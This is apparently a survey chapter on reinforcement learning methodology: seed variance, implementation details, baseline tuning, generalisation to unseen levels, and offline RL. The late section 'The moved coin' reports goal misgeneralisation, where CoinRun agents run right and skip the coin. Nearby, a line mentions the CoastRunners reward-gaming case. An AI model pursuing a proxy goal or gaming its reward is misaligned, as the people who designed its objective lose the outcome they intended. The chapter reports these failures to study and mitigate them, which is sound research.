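In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) report both overall and per-game results for an agent that discovers reusable skills. They tested it with the same settings on ten games that require difficult exploration or long-term planning, and they claim the best results only on those games and only among agents that learn from a single stream of experience. The largest gains came in games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, as one would expect if the skills help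 with exploration. The ten-game results don't establish whether the agent would also lead over all 57 games.

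## Comparing two algorithms: seeds, tuning and code

Suppose a paper reports that a new algorithm averages 3,000 on Hopper and an established one, the *baseline*, averages 2,700, with five seeds for each. The gap could come from the new algorithm's central idea, which is the usual conclusion, but it could also come from lucky seeds, programming details unrelated to the idea, or more careful tuning of the new method. Researchers have tested each of these other explanations on well-known algorithms.

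### Ten runs of one algorithm

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. Although both groups used the same algorithm, their learning curves were far apart, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016, which readers would normally take as strong evidence that two algorithms differ.

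The experiment proves that this can happen, but not how often. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and Henderson and colleagues showed one. Still, five seeds was a high number at the time. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five or fewer, as did their own.

Some papers also reported only the best few of a larger number of runs, as Henderson and colleagues point out. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several known codebases included a routine for finding the best seed. Running such a search for the new algorithm but not for the baseline can make the new algorithm look better even when the two perform equally well.

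In many cases, error bars would have shown readers that a comparison was inconclusive. On Walker2d, an actor-critic method called ACKTR averaged 2,285 and another, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), averaged 1,582. ACKTR's average was 44% higher, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −81% to +112%, so the runs could not show which method was better.

Henderson and colleagues also suggested a way to check whether an experiment has enough runs. The researcher multiplies an algorithm's scores by 1.25, draws many bootstrap samples, and counts how often a significance test detects this artificial improvement. If the test usually fails to detect it, the experiment needs more runs. Five runs were enough for TRPO on Hopper, where its results were stable, but not in less stable cases.

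### One name, several programs

A researcher who needs a baseline usually downloads a program for it or writes one. Henderson and colleagues compared three programs for TRPO and three for DDPG, using the same network sizes and settings:

| Algorithm and program | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, original code | 2,674 | 1,939 |
| TRPO, rllab | 1,303 | 834 |
| TRPO, OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 | 205 |
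| DDPG, OpenAI Baselines | 1,632 | 4,198 |
| DDPG, rllabplusplus | 593 | 2,771 |
| DDPG, rllab | 749 | 1,573 |

Of the three TRPO implementations, OpenAI's was the best on Hopper and the worst on HalfCheetah. A new method that scored 2,000 on HalfCheetah would beat one implementation of DDPG and lose to the other two, although a results table might label any of them simply "DDPG". The implementations differed in details that papers often leave out, such as the optimiser that fits the value estimates.

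### Why PPO beat TRPO

PPO replaced TRPO as a standard method after its developers reported better scores. Both algorithms improve a policy by making actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. Both also limit how far the policy can move in one update, because data from the old policy says little about a very different one. They differ in how they set the limit. TRPO restricts the average KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. PPO uses the ratio

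ρ = (new probability of the action) / (old probability of the action)

and maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where A is the action's *advantage*, meaning how much better it did than expected, and "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a good action that had a probability of 0.5 brings no further gain once its probability passes 0.6. Researchers widely credited this clipping for PPO's better results.

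*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) lists nine other details in OpenAI's PPO code that the PPO paper barely described or left out. For example, the code divides rewards by a running standard deviation, rescales observations, sets the network's initial weights in a special way and, on some tasks, lowers the learning rate during training. None of these depends on clipping, so a programmer can add most of them to TRPO.

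Engstrom and colleagues therefore tested both algorithms with and without the details, training at least 80 agents for each average:

| Task | TRPO without details | PPO without details | TRPO with details | PPO with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 2,735 | 3,050 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,142 | 2,466 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 674 | 1,030 | 806 |

The usual comparison is between the first and last columns, where PPO leads by 470 points on Hopper. Most of that lead comes from the details, whichever change is made first. Switching from TRPO to PPO without the details adds 99 points, and then adding the details supplies the other 371, or 79% of the lead. If the details are added first, they account for 423 points and the switch for 47.

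The results on the other tasks are less clear. On Walker2d, switching to PPO lowers the score by 56 points without the details but raises it by 242 with them, so the two changes interact and neither accounts for a fixed share of the improvement. On Humanoid, TRPO with the details beats PPO by 224 points. The 95% intervals for the last two columns don't overlap on either task, so Engstrom and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of algorithm had no significant effect once the details were equal is too strong.

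Unequal tuning may explain part of the Humanoid result. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of details for TRPO but ran PPO with OpenAI's standard combination. The Humanoid scores are far below the nearly 5,000 points an agent earns for standing still, so most of these agents must have fallen early.

They also removed the clipping and kept a tuned set of details. This version averaged 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. Clipping seems to help on Walker2d, but PPO does about as well without it on Humanoid. One reason clipping can make little difference is that ρ starts each update at 1, inside the limits, so the first step is the same with or without it. The size of that step depends on the learning rate, among other things, and the largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit.

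Someone who only wants a good program can use PPO with its implementation details and ignore this problem. It matters to researchers who want to build on the idea behind PPO, because clipping was credited with benchmark scores that were largely due to other parts of the program. The importance of implementation is now commonly taught, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the implementation "part of the algorithm".

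### Retuning the baseline

Comparing two algorithms with the same settings may be unfair to one of them. Henderson and colleagues tested PPO and DDPG on HalfCheetah with two sizes of policy network. With two layers of 64 units, DDPG led by about 2,000 points. With layers of 400 and 300 units, DDPG improved, PPO's score fell to −1,180, and the gap grew to almost 6,800 points. The larger network was a poor choice for PPO unless the researcher also changed other settings, such as the learning rate.

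Researchers can instead tune each algorithm separately, but they have more reason to tune their own. Even when they try to tune both fairly, the baseline can end up at a disadvantage, as happened on Atari 100k.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimPLe, which trains a network to predict the next screen and reward. The agent trains with PPO for 15.2 million steps in this simulated game and plays only 100,000 steps of the real one. In more than half of the games, Rainbow needed at least twice as much real experience to match SimPLe's score, and in Freeway it needed more than ten times as much.

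Kaiser and colleagues had tuned Rainbow for its performance after a million steps, because researchers did not usually test it on fewer. An algorithm with settings that work well over a million steps may learn too slowly to improve much in the first 100,000.

van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, had a theoretical reason to doubt SimPLe's lead. Rainbow stores its past steps and trains on them repeatedly, which they call *replay*. A perfect model that starts from a stored state and repeats the stored action would produce exactly the step already in memory. An imperfect model should do no better, so an agent with replay should be able to compete if it trains on its memories often enough. The argument doesn't fully cover SimPLe, whose imagined games typically run for 50 steps and can reach situations that are not in memory.

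Van Hasselt and colleagues then retuned Rainbow for the short benchmark, and it beat SimPLe's published scores with less experience and less computation. Agarwal and colleagues later tested this agent under the name DER. The result did not establish which method was better, because the SimPLe scores came from its first preprint, and Kaiser and colleagues later improved them. In the final comparison, each method did better in 13 of the 26 games.

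The clear advantage of learning a model disappeared once both sides had tuned for the same task. But van Hasselt and colleagues argue that a model can still help in ways that replay can't, for instance by looking several moves ahead before choosing an action. In a small maze, agents that looked further ahead learned faster.

### How many seeds are enough

More seeds would at least reduce the role of luck. Jordan and colleagues measured how many seeds a benchmark needs, using eight algorithms and 14 environments small enough to run a huge number of times, including cart-pole, mountain car, three versions of a pinball game, and simple grids and chains of states. The algorithms had no settings for the user to choose, so tuning was not a source of error.

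The experiment had three stages:

1. Run every algorithm on every environment about 334,000 times, or some 37 million runs in total, and treat the results as the truth.
2. Draw small sets of runs from this collection, as if each set were one paper's experiment, with 10 to 1,000 seeds per algorithm and environment. Repeat this 1,000 times for each size.
3. Compute 95% bootstrap intervals for each imaginary paper and check whether they contain the true averages.

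Correct intervals should fail in at most 5% of the papers. Jordan and colleagues concluded that the intervals need at least 100 seeds to be reliable when every environment has equal weight, although one of their captions gives 50. With weights from Nash averaging, the intervals were reliable at somewhat more than 10 seeds, but only because they were too wide to separate the algorithms.

Even reliable intervals may not identify the best algorithm, because they can overlap. Jordan and colleagues counted how many algorithms had intervals that overlapped with the leader's. They found that identifying the best one could take hundreds of seeds, or 1,000 or more with Nash weights, unless one algorithm dominated in every environment. Highly cited papers often used one, three or five seeds. Using 100 would multiply the computing bill by at least 20, which few laboratories can afford when one run takes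 hours or days.

Small samples are unreliable partly because the results of many algorithms are not spread evenly around their average. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, ran DQN on cart-pole 250 times with standard settings. About 70% of the runs scored around 20, no better than random play, and about 30% scored around 250. The average was about 89, a score that hardly any run produced.

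With three seeds, the chance that all three fail is 0.7³, or 34%. The bootstrap resamples only the existing runs, so in those cases it would give a narrow interval around 20 that excludes the true average. With ten seeds, the chance that all fail drops to 3%.

### Why close competitors need more runs

Even with well-behaved scores, the number of runs rises steeply as two algorithms get closer. The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. A standard rule of thumb for the number of runs per algorithm is

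n ≈ 16 σ² / d²

where d is the true gap between the averages and σ is the standard deviation between runs. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a test at the 5% level.

| Gap between averages | Runs per algorithm |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 16 |
| Half a standard deviation | 64 |
| A fifth | 400 |
| A tenth | 1,600 |

The interval widths in the Hopper results of Engstrom and colleagues imply a standard deviation of very roughly 400 to 600 points. With that much variation, fewer than 20 runs of each algorithm would usually be enough to detect the 470-point gap between PPO with its implementation details and TRPO without them. Detecting the 99-point gap between the two algorithms without any of these details would take about 450 runs of each. So as a field matures and new methods bring smaller improvements, the number of runs needed to detect them grows much faster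 than the improvements shrink.

Most papers probably need fewer runs than the highest figures from Jordan and colleagues. They counted two algorithms as different only when their confidence intervals did not overlap, which takes about twice as many runs as testing the difference directly. They also widened the intervals to allow for many comparisons. In their results, using more environments reduced the uncertainty, so a suite of 57 games may need fewer seeds per game, especially with a less variable measure such as the IQM. Three seeds are still too few to distinguish algorithms that perform similarly.

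### One setting for all tasks

Tuning makes the problem worse. A researcher who tries 50 settings with three runs each and keeps the best one will often pick a setting that got lucky. The same thing happens when researchers choose among variants of an algorithm. Patterson and colleagues simulated 10,000 papers that compared four algorithms and tuned each one separately for every environment. These are the shares that ranked the algorithms wrongly:

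| Environment | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cart-pole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

To fix this, they choose one setting for all the environments. They first run every setting a few times on every environment and replace each score with the fraction of all runs on that environment that scored lower. They then pick the setting with the best average and run it again many times with new seeds. Averaging over environments removes much of the luck from the choice, and the new runs measure the chosen setting separately from the runs used to choose it.

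With three runs for choosing settings and 250 for the final measurement, the overall ranking of the four algorithms was correct in all 10,000 simulated papers. The procedure took 1,762 hours of processor time, compared with 2,208 hours for separate tuning with ten runs per setting. Patterson and colleagues estimate that such an experiment costs about $40 in rented computing.

Using a single setting for every task also changes what the benchmark measures. One version of DQN looked reliable when tuned for each task, but with a single setting it did worse than random play on Cliff World and Lunar Lander. People who can't tune an algorithm for a new problem need to know this, though those who can may care more about the results with per-task tuning. A single setting is also less reliable for ranking algorithms on any one environment, and a well-funded laboratory can still gain an advantage by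 repeatedly redesigning its algorithm until it does well.

Bellemare and colleagues proposed tuning on a few Atari games and testing on the rest. This approach worked less well when Patterson and colleagues tuned on two of their six environments, as the ranking varied widely even with 100 runs per setting. But the six environments have little in common, and settings may carry over better between Atari games, which share a screen format and controls.

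Patterson and colleagues also used the method on a larger scale to settle a disagreement about DDPG, an algorithm that explores by adding random noise to its actions. Its designers used Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, in which each value resembles the last. Later researchers switched to independent noise and said it made no difference, but published no evidence. Patterson's team tried 36 settings on 28 Control Suite tasks, then ran the best one 30 times per task, and found no meaningful difference overall. The experiment took about 1.3 years of computing on one graphics processor, so the method takes little compute only on tasks that are quick to run.

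### Shared records of old runs

Researchers could devote more resources to new algorithms if they did not have to rerun the old ones. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) presents a public collection of nearly 25,000 training runs from a dozen software libraries, totalling more than eight years of running time. Each record contains the returns during training, internal measurements such as the size of policy changes, the hardware load, all the settings, the software versions and the exact command used. A tool prints the commands needed to repeat some of the runs.

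Published graphs are a poor substitute for such records. In the influential papers that Huang and colleagues examined, the shaded band around a learning curve could mean a standard deviation, half a standard deviation, the full range of runs or a 95% confidence interval, and some papers did not explain it.

As a demonstration, they tested a change to how PPO estimates values on 15 tasks. They took the standard PPO results from the collection and ran only the changed version, which did worse on Atari and about as well on the other tasks. But they ran it three times per task, far too few to detect a small difference. Stored runs save at most half the computation in a two-way comparison, because the new algorithm still needs its own seeds.

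Stored baselines can also preserve unfair tuning. A stored Rainbow run tuned for a million steps would have misled Kaiser and colleagues just as their own run did. Huang and colleagues list other problems, including different names for the same measurement across libraries and the lack of a system for tracking changes to the records.

### Experiments on how an algorithm works

Jordan and colleagues doubt that most laboratories will ever have the resources for rigorous rankings, and they point out that a ranking doesn't show why an algorithm won. They want researchers to rely more on *scientific testing*, meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. They surveyed 144 reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, excluding purely theoretical ones. Of the 144, 131 (91%) compared methods on benchmarks and 51 (35%) included a scientific test.

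Their own example concerns exploration. One approach pays the agent a bonus for trying things it has rarely done:

bonus = β / √n

where n is how often the agent has taken that action in that state, and β sets the size of the bonus. Another approach starts episodes in places the agent has seldom visited. Jordan and colleagues compared them in a small maze of four rooms with a nearby goal worth 5 points and a more distant one worth 10. The maze is simple enough to compute the best achievable value of every state, so they could measure how much each method had learned about the whole maze and not only about its usual route.

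The agents that started in rarely visited places learned good behaviour across more of the maze. The bonus worked only if β suited the rewards. When β was too small, the agent settled for the nearby goal, and when β was too large, the agent almost ignored both goals until the bonus had faded. A benchmark run with one value of β would have produced a winner without showing how the bonus depended on β. None of the methods came close to the best possible values. Jordan and colleagues had not expected this and left the question for another experiment.

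These tests used 100 runs per condition, which is feasible in a tiny maze, but an explanation found there may not hold for a large neural network playing Atari. Jordan and colleagues accept this limitation. They would keep benchmarks to check that an idea still works outside the controlled setting, but would make weaker claims about which algorithm ranks first.

### Tasks with a known best policy

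Diagnostic environments make such experiments possible on a wider range of tasks. One example is bsuite, a 2020 collection with separate experiments for abilities such as exploring, coping with noise and handling rewards of different sizes. Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026) object in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* that bsuite offers only discrete actions and doesn't let researchers vary each source of difficulty freely.

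Pleiss and colleagues instead generate tasks from a known answer. They first create a random neural network and declare it the optimal policy. States and actions are lists of numbers between 0 and 1. At each step, the environment computes the optimal action and compares it with the agent's:

similarity = 1 − average difference between the two actions

reward = max(0, 4 × (similarity − 0.75))

An agent that always chooses 0.5 has an average similarity of about 0.75, so the formula sets the reward to zero at that level. If the agent's numbers are off by 0.1 on average, the similarity is 0.9 and the reward is 0.6. A perfect agent earns 1 per step, or 100 in a standard episode. Researchers therefore know exactly how far an agent is from the optimum, as they do with the linear quadratic regulator.

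They can also change one difficulty at a time, such as the number of state variables, the complexity of the optimal policy or the delay before rewards arrive. In tests with ten seeds, PPO performed better with delayed rewards than SAC and TD3, a successor to DDPG. SAC was the most robust to large numbers of states and actions. TD3 did very well on simple tasks, but its performance fell fastest as the number of variables grew. All three used the default settings of one software library, so some of these differences may come from the settings rather than the algorithms.

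Building the task around a known answer also makes it unusual. In the standard version, the agent can match the optimal action in any state it reaches, so the action with the highest immediate reward is always the best one in the long run. Even an agent with a discount factor of 0 could learn the optimal policy. The tasks can therefore show precisely how an algorithm handles many variables or late rewards, but not whether it can give up a reward now to earn a larger one later.

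## Testing agents on levels they did not train on

Most of the scores discussed so far come from agents tested on the same game or robot they trained on. A high score there doesn't show whether the agent learned a general skill. An agent that solves every maze in its training set may have learned how to navigate mazes, or it may have memorised a route through each one. If it memorised the routes, it will do badly in new mazes, a failure known as *agent overfitting*.

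Researchers measure this failure with the *generalisation gap*:

gap = average return on training levels − average return on unseen levels

The training and test levels have to come from the same source, because if the test levels were harder, the gap between the agent's scores on the two sets would partly measure that difficulty. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this kind of test *zero-shot* because the agent gets no training on the new levels before the test.

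The gap between an agent's scores on its training levels and on new levels can be very large. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on a single hand-made level of a Zelda game scored close to the maximum on that level but often scored below random play on others.

### How seeds make a training set

Measuring the gap reliably takes far more levels than people can design by hand. With *procedural generation*, a program builds each level from random choices, such as where to put the walls and monsters. A level seed determines those choices, so the same seed always produces the same level. Researchers can therefore train an agent on one range of seeds and test it on unseen levels from the remaining seeds.

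For example, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* uses these settings for the Procgen games:

```
training:  start_level = 0,    num_levels = 200
testing:   start_level = 200,  num_levels = 0
```

The agent trains on levels 0 to 199 and is tested on levels from 200 onwards, with `num_levels` set to 0 so that the number of test levels is unlimited. The agent therefore never trains on the test levels. But researchers can see the test scores while they adjust their algorithm, so they can still overfit the algorithm to the test levels.

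### Memorised mazes

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) tested how much an agent can memorise. The agents moved through small mazes, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding objects with negative ones. The best possible return in every maze was 2.1.

They also made a version in which each object's reward in a training maze had a 50% chance of changing sign. The changes were fixed for each maze, so an object might be good in one maze and bad in another. An agent could score well only by recognising the maze and remembering which of its objects were good. These are the average returns of the three best agents on the simplest mazes:

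| Training mazes | Normal rewards, training | Normal rewards, unseen | Random signs, training | Random signs, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, all four training scores were perfect, although the agent trained on 10 mazes learned almost nothing that helped on new ones. With random reward signs, agents could memorise 1,000 mazes nearly perfectly. This shows that the networks can memorise, but not that they always do. When the rewards followed a simple rule, agents trained on 1,000 mazes learned it well enough to score 2.0 on unseen mazes.

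Zhang and colleagues then found that sticky actions, which expose agents that replay a fixed sequence of moves, did not expose this kind of memorisation. Overfitted agents still scored well on their training mazes when the environment sometimes repeated an action or started them in a random place. An agent that recognises a maze can recover from one wrong step, so the problem showed up only in new mazes.

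The type of network mattered too. With 1,000 normal training mazes, fully connected networks also had a perfect training score but scored only 1.6 on unseen mazes, compared with 2.0 for convolutional networks. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, which suits a task where an object has the same value wherever it appears.

### CoinRun

OpenAI built the game CoinRun to measure the generalisation gap. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to run and jump past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward, and hitting an obstacle ends the episode.

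Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. Another set had no limit, so that almost every episode used a new level, about two million in all. They compared the small convolutional network from DQN with the deeper one from IMPALA. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agents solved, averaged over five seeds:

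| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, unseen | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| No limit | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks had a gap of about 33 percentage points. With 4,000, the gap was 12 points for the small network and 2 for the deeper one. On the training levels, the two networks looked equally good with 100 levels and fairly similar with 500, but with 500 the deeper one solved 10 points more of the unseen levels.

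The gap can also shrink because the agent does worse on the training levels. When the number of training levels rose from 100 to 16,000, the small network's gap fell by 31 points, but 10 of those came from a lower score on the training levels. An agent that has learned nothing has a gap of about zero, so researchers need to report the score on unseen levels as well as the gap.

The number of training levels an agent needs depends on the task. In a maze game from the same paper, agents trained on 16,000 levels solved 99.2% of those but only 87.5% of new ones. The gap closed at about 128,000 training levels.

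### What narrows the gap

Supervised learning has a set of techniques, known as *regularisation*, for making a network less dependent on the details of its training data. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning researchers rarely used them because they bring no visible benefit when training and test levels are the same. They tried several on CoinRun with 500 training levels:

- **Weight penalty (L2).** The training objective includes a cost proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which discourages large weights.
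- **Dropout.** The program switches off a random share of the network's units during training. A share of 10% worked best.
- **Data augmentation.** The program covers parts of each image with randomly coloured rectangles.
- **Batch normalisation.** The network rescales its internal signals using the averages of the current batch of data.

All four methods improved performance on unseen levels, though dropout helped less than the weight penalty. Combining the three methods other than dropout worked only slightly better than using one alone, perhaps because they address similar causes of overfitting.

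Adding randomness to the agent's behaviour helped even more. Cobbe and colleagues either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or gave it a larger bonus for keeping its policy varied. However, these agents trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as those with the weight penalty, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Randomness can reduce overfitting in one game without preventing it in general, so this result does not contradict that of Zhang and colleagues, whose agents could overfit despite sticky actions. Cobbe and colleagues expected the effect of randomness to vary between environments.

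### Procgen's 16 games

A technique that works on CoinRun might not work on other games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced Procgen, which consists of CoinRun and 15 other games with generated levels. All of them use 64-by-64-pixel images and the same 15 actions, so one program can train on every game. The standard test of generalisation trains agents on 500 levels, or 200 in an easier version that needs about an eighth of the computing power.

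PPO agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost all the games, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and unseen levels. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels also raised the score on the training levels. In supervised learning, training performance usually falls as the dataset grows, because a larger dataset is harder to fit. The researchers think the agents improved because a large set includes easy levels that teach skills they can use on harder ones.

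They also tested what happens when a game always presents its levels in the same order, as many Atari games do. The agent started every episode on the first level and moved to the next whenever it succeeded. In most games, it became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers then chose the levels at random, they found that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general. An agent can therefore seem to make steady progress through a game while only memorising its opening levels.

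Larger networks did better on unseen levels, while the small DQN network almost completely failed to train. In some games, the gap between performance on training levels and unseen levels was small only because the agents did badly on both. Researchers are still examining how to interpret this gap, for example in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026).

### Easier versions of Atari games

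Atari games have no level generator, but many have alternative modes and difficulty settings. In 2018, Jesse Farebrother, Marlos Machado and Michael Bowling used these to test DQN agents on variants of the game they had trained on. The agents generalised poorly, although a weight penalty and dropout helped. But some variants are harder than the original, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the agent overfitted.

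Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by making most of their variants easier. Their software, HackAtari, changes values in the emulated console's memory while a game runs. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and one variant stops all the cars. A variant of Kangaroo removes the monkeys and the coconuts they throw.

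In Pong, the computer's paddle normally follows the height of the ball. Earlier research found that agents used that paddle's position to decide where to move their own. One variant of the game in HackAtari freezes the computer's paddle while the ball travels towards the agent, so the paddle no longer shows where the ball is. An agent that relies on the paddle then misses the ball, although a person watching the ball would hardly be affected.

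Blüml and colleagues tested agents trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions. They also had about 130 people each practise one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then play the original and a variant for 15 minutes each. People scored higher on the variant than on the original in 13 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its score on the variant in 10 of the 15 games.

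The study also tested agents that receive a list of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in performance.

These results show that agents can master a game while relying on details that people ignore. They don't show how often this happens, because Blüml and colleagues chose variants where most agents did worse and where the researchers expected people to do at least as well. The comparison also favoured people because they could keep learning during their 15 minutes on the variant, while the agents could not. On a broader set of variants, IMPALA's average stayed above the human reference score.

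### The moved coin

An agent can have no generalisation gap and still have learned the wrong thing. In standard CoinRun, the coin is at the far right of every level, including the unseen ones, so an agent that seeks the coin and one that always moves right get the same score. The deeper network's 98% on unseen levels doesn't show which behaviour it learned.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) separated the two possibilities by training an agent on normal levels and then moving the coin to a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent remains competent in a new situation but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal. By contrast, an agent that falls into a pit or gets stuck has failed to generalise its capabilities.

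Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's behaviour. One assumes that the agent is pursuing some goal, and the other assumes that it follows a fixed rule without a goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when

reward is low, and p(behaviour | some goal) > p(behaviour | no goal)

They calculated these probabilities in a small grid world, where the definition correctly distinguished an agent that went to the goal's old position from one that had memorised a route and got lost. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

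An average score can hide the problem even after the coin has moved. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found in *CoinRun* that a standard agent still collected the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 such levels. A simple policy that kept moving and jumping to the right, without using the screen, collected it in 55.5%, because the coin is often on the way. The researchers had to watch the agent to see what it was doing, and in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

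Langosco and colleagues also changed the wall at the end of the level so that the agent could pass through it. The agent did so in all 114 trials where it reached the wall, although its value estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, so neither had learned the goal of getting the coin.

Training on more levels of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested had trained on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right. But when Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere.

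To make such a change, the researcher has to know which coincidence the agent might rely on. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a more automatic method, in which a second program searches for training levels with high *regret*, where the agent's return is far below the best possible. An agent that always runs right has high regret in levels where the coin is elsewhere, so it would train on more of those levels. The method still needs a level generator that can put the coin in other places.

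Whether the agent has made a mistake is debatable. During training, running right always earned the full reward, and nothing indicated that the coin mattered more than the end of the level. In another experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that is wrong depends on whether the designer cared about colour or shape, and the training levels did not show which.

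Goal misgeneralisation differs from the failure in CoastRunners, where the reward didn't match what the designers wanted. CoinRun's reward is correct, and the agent scores badly on it when the coin is in a new place.

### When the training task is the real task

Testing on unseen levels is less important if the agent will only be used on the task it trained on. Reinforcement learning researchers traditionally studied learning in a single environment, and a controller for one machine may never need to work on another. Zhang and colleagues compare such specialisation to human muscle memory. A practised cyclist rides efficiently without thinking, but may need months to relearn on a bicycle whose handlebars steer in reverse.

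Heating and cooling systems provide a practical test, since a controller can be specialised for one building or designed to work in many. Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026), in *Building2Building*, generated 6,000 simulated buildings of six types and set aside 10% for testing. At each step, the agent loses reward for deviations from the target temperature and, in some tasks, for using energy:

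reward = −(average squared temperature error) − w × (relative energy use)

In one experiment with single-family houses, they set w to zero and trained 100 specialists, each on one of the test houses. They also trained general agents that switched to a new training house after every episode, and a version of these that received details such as the house's floor area and year of construction. The specialists did best by a substantial margin, followed by the general agents with the extra details. The general agents kept most of the unseen houses near the target temperature but failed in a few.

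The specialists' lead supports fitting an agent closely to its task when the task is known. However, the general agents saw little variety in training. Each trained for 4 million steps in episodes of 25,920 steps, so it saw at most about 160 of the 900 available houses. CoinRun agents often needed thousands of levels, so longer training on more houses might narrow the gap.

Another drawback of specialists is that someone has to build an accurate simulation of every building. In this experiment, each specialist was tested in the same simulation it had trained in. A real house would differ somewhat from its simulation, so even a specialist would have to generalise once installed.

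## D4RL and learning from fixed datasets

Many tasks have no accurate simulation to train in, and an untrained agent that experimented on the real system could do expensive or dangerous things. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) gives healthcare, education, robotics and self-driving cars as examples. These fields often have records of what people or earlier programs did and what happened next. In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns its policy from a fixed dataset of such records and doesn't act in the environment until training is over.

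Each record lists a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The simplest way to use the records is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to predict the recorded action from the state. A cloned policy ignores the rewards and usually does about as well as whoever produced the data. Offline reinforcement learning uses the rewards to try to do better.

### Why untried actions look good

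DQN, SAC and TD3 already learn from stored experience, so it might seem enough to load the dataset into their memory and stop collecting new data. This usually fails. These algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s. In simplified form, they move each estimate towards the target

r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the action that the current policy would choose in the next state. The dataset contains s′, but it may have no example of that action there. The network outputs a value for it anyway, and this value can be far too high or far too low.

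The errors don't cancel out, because the policy picks the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose the data for some state include two actions, truly worth 5 and 6, and the network has estimated both correctly. Eight other actions that never appear in the data are all worth 2, but the network's estimates for them range from −4 to 9. The policy picks the action estimated at 9, and the error spreads to earlier states because their targets use that estimate.

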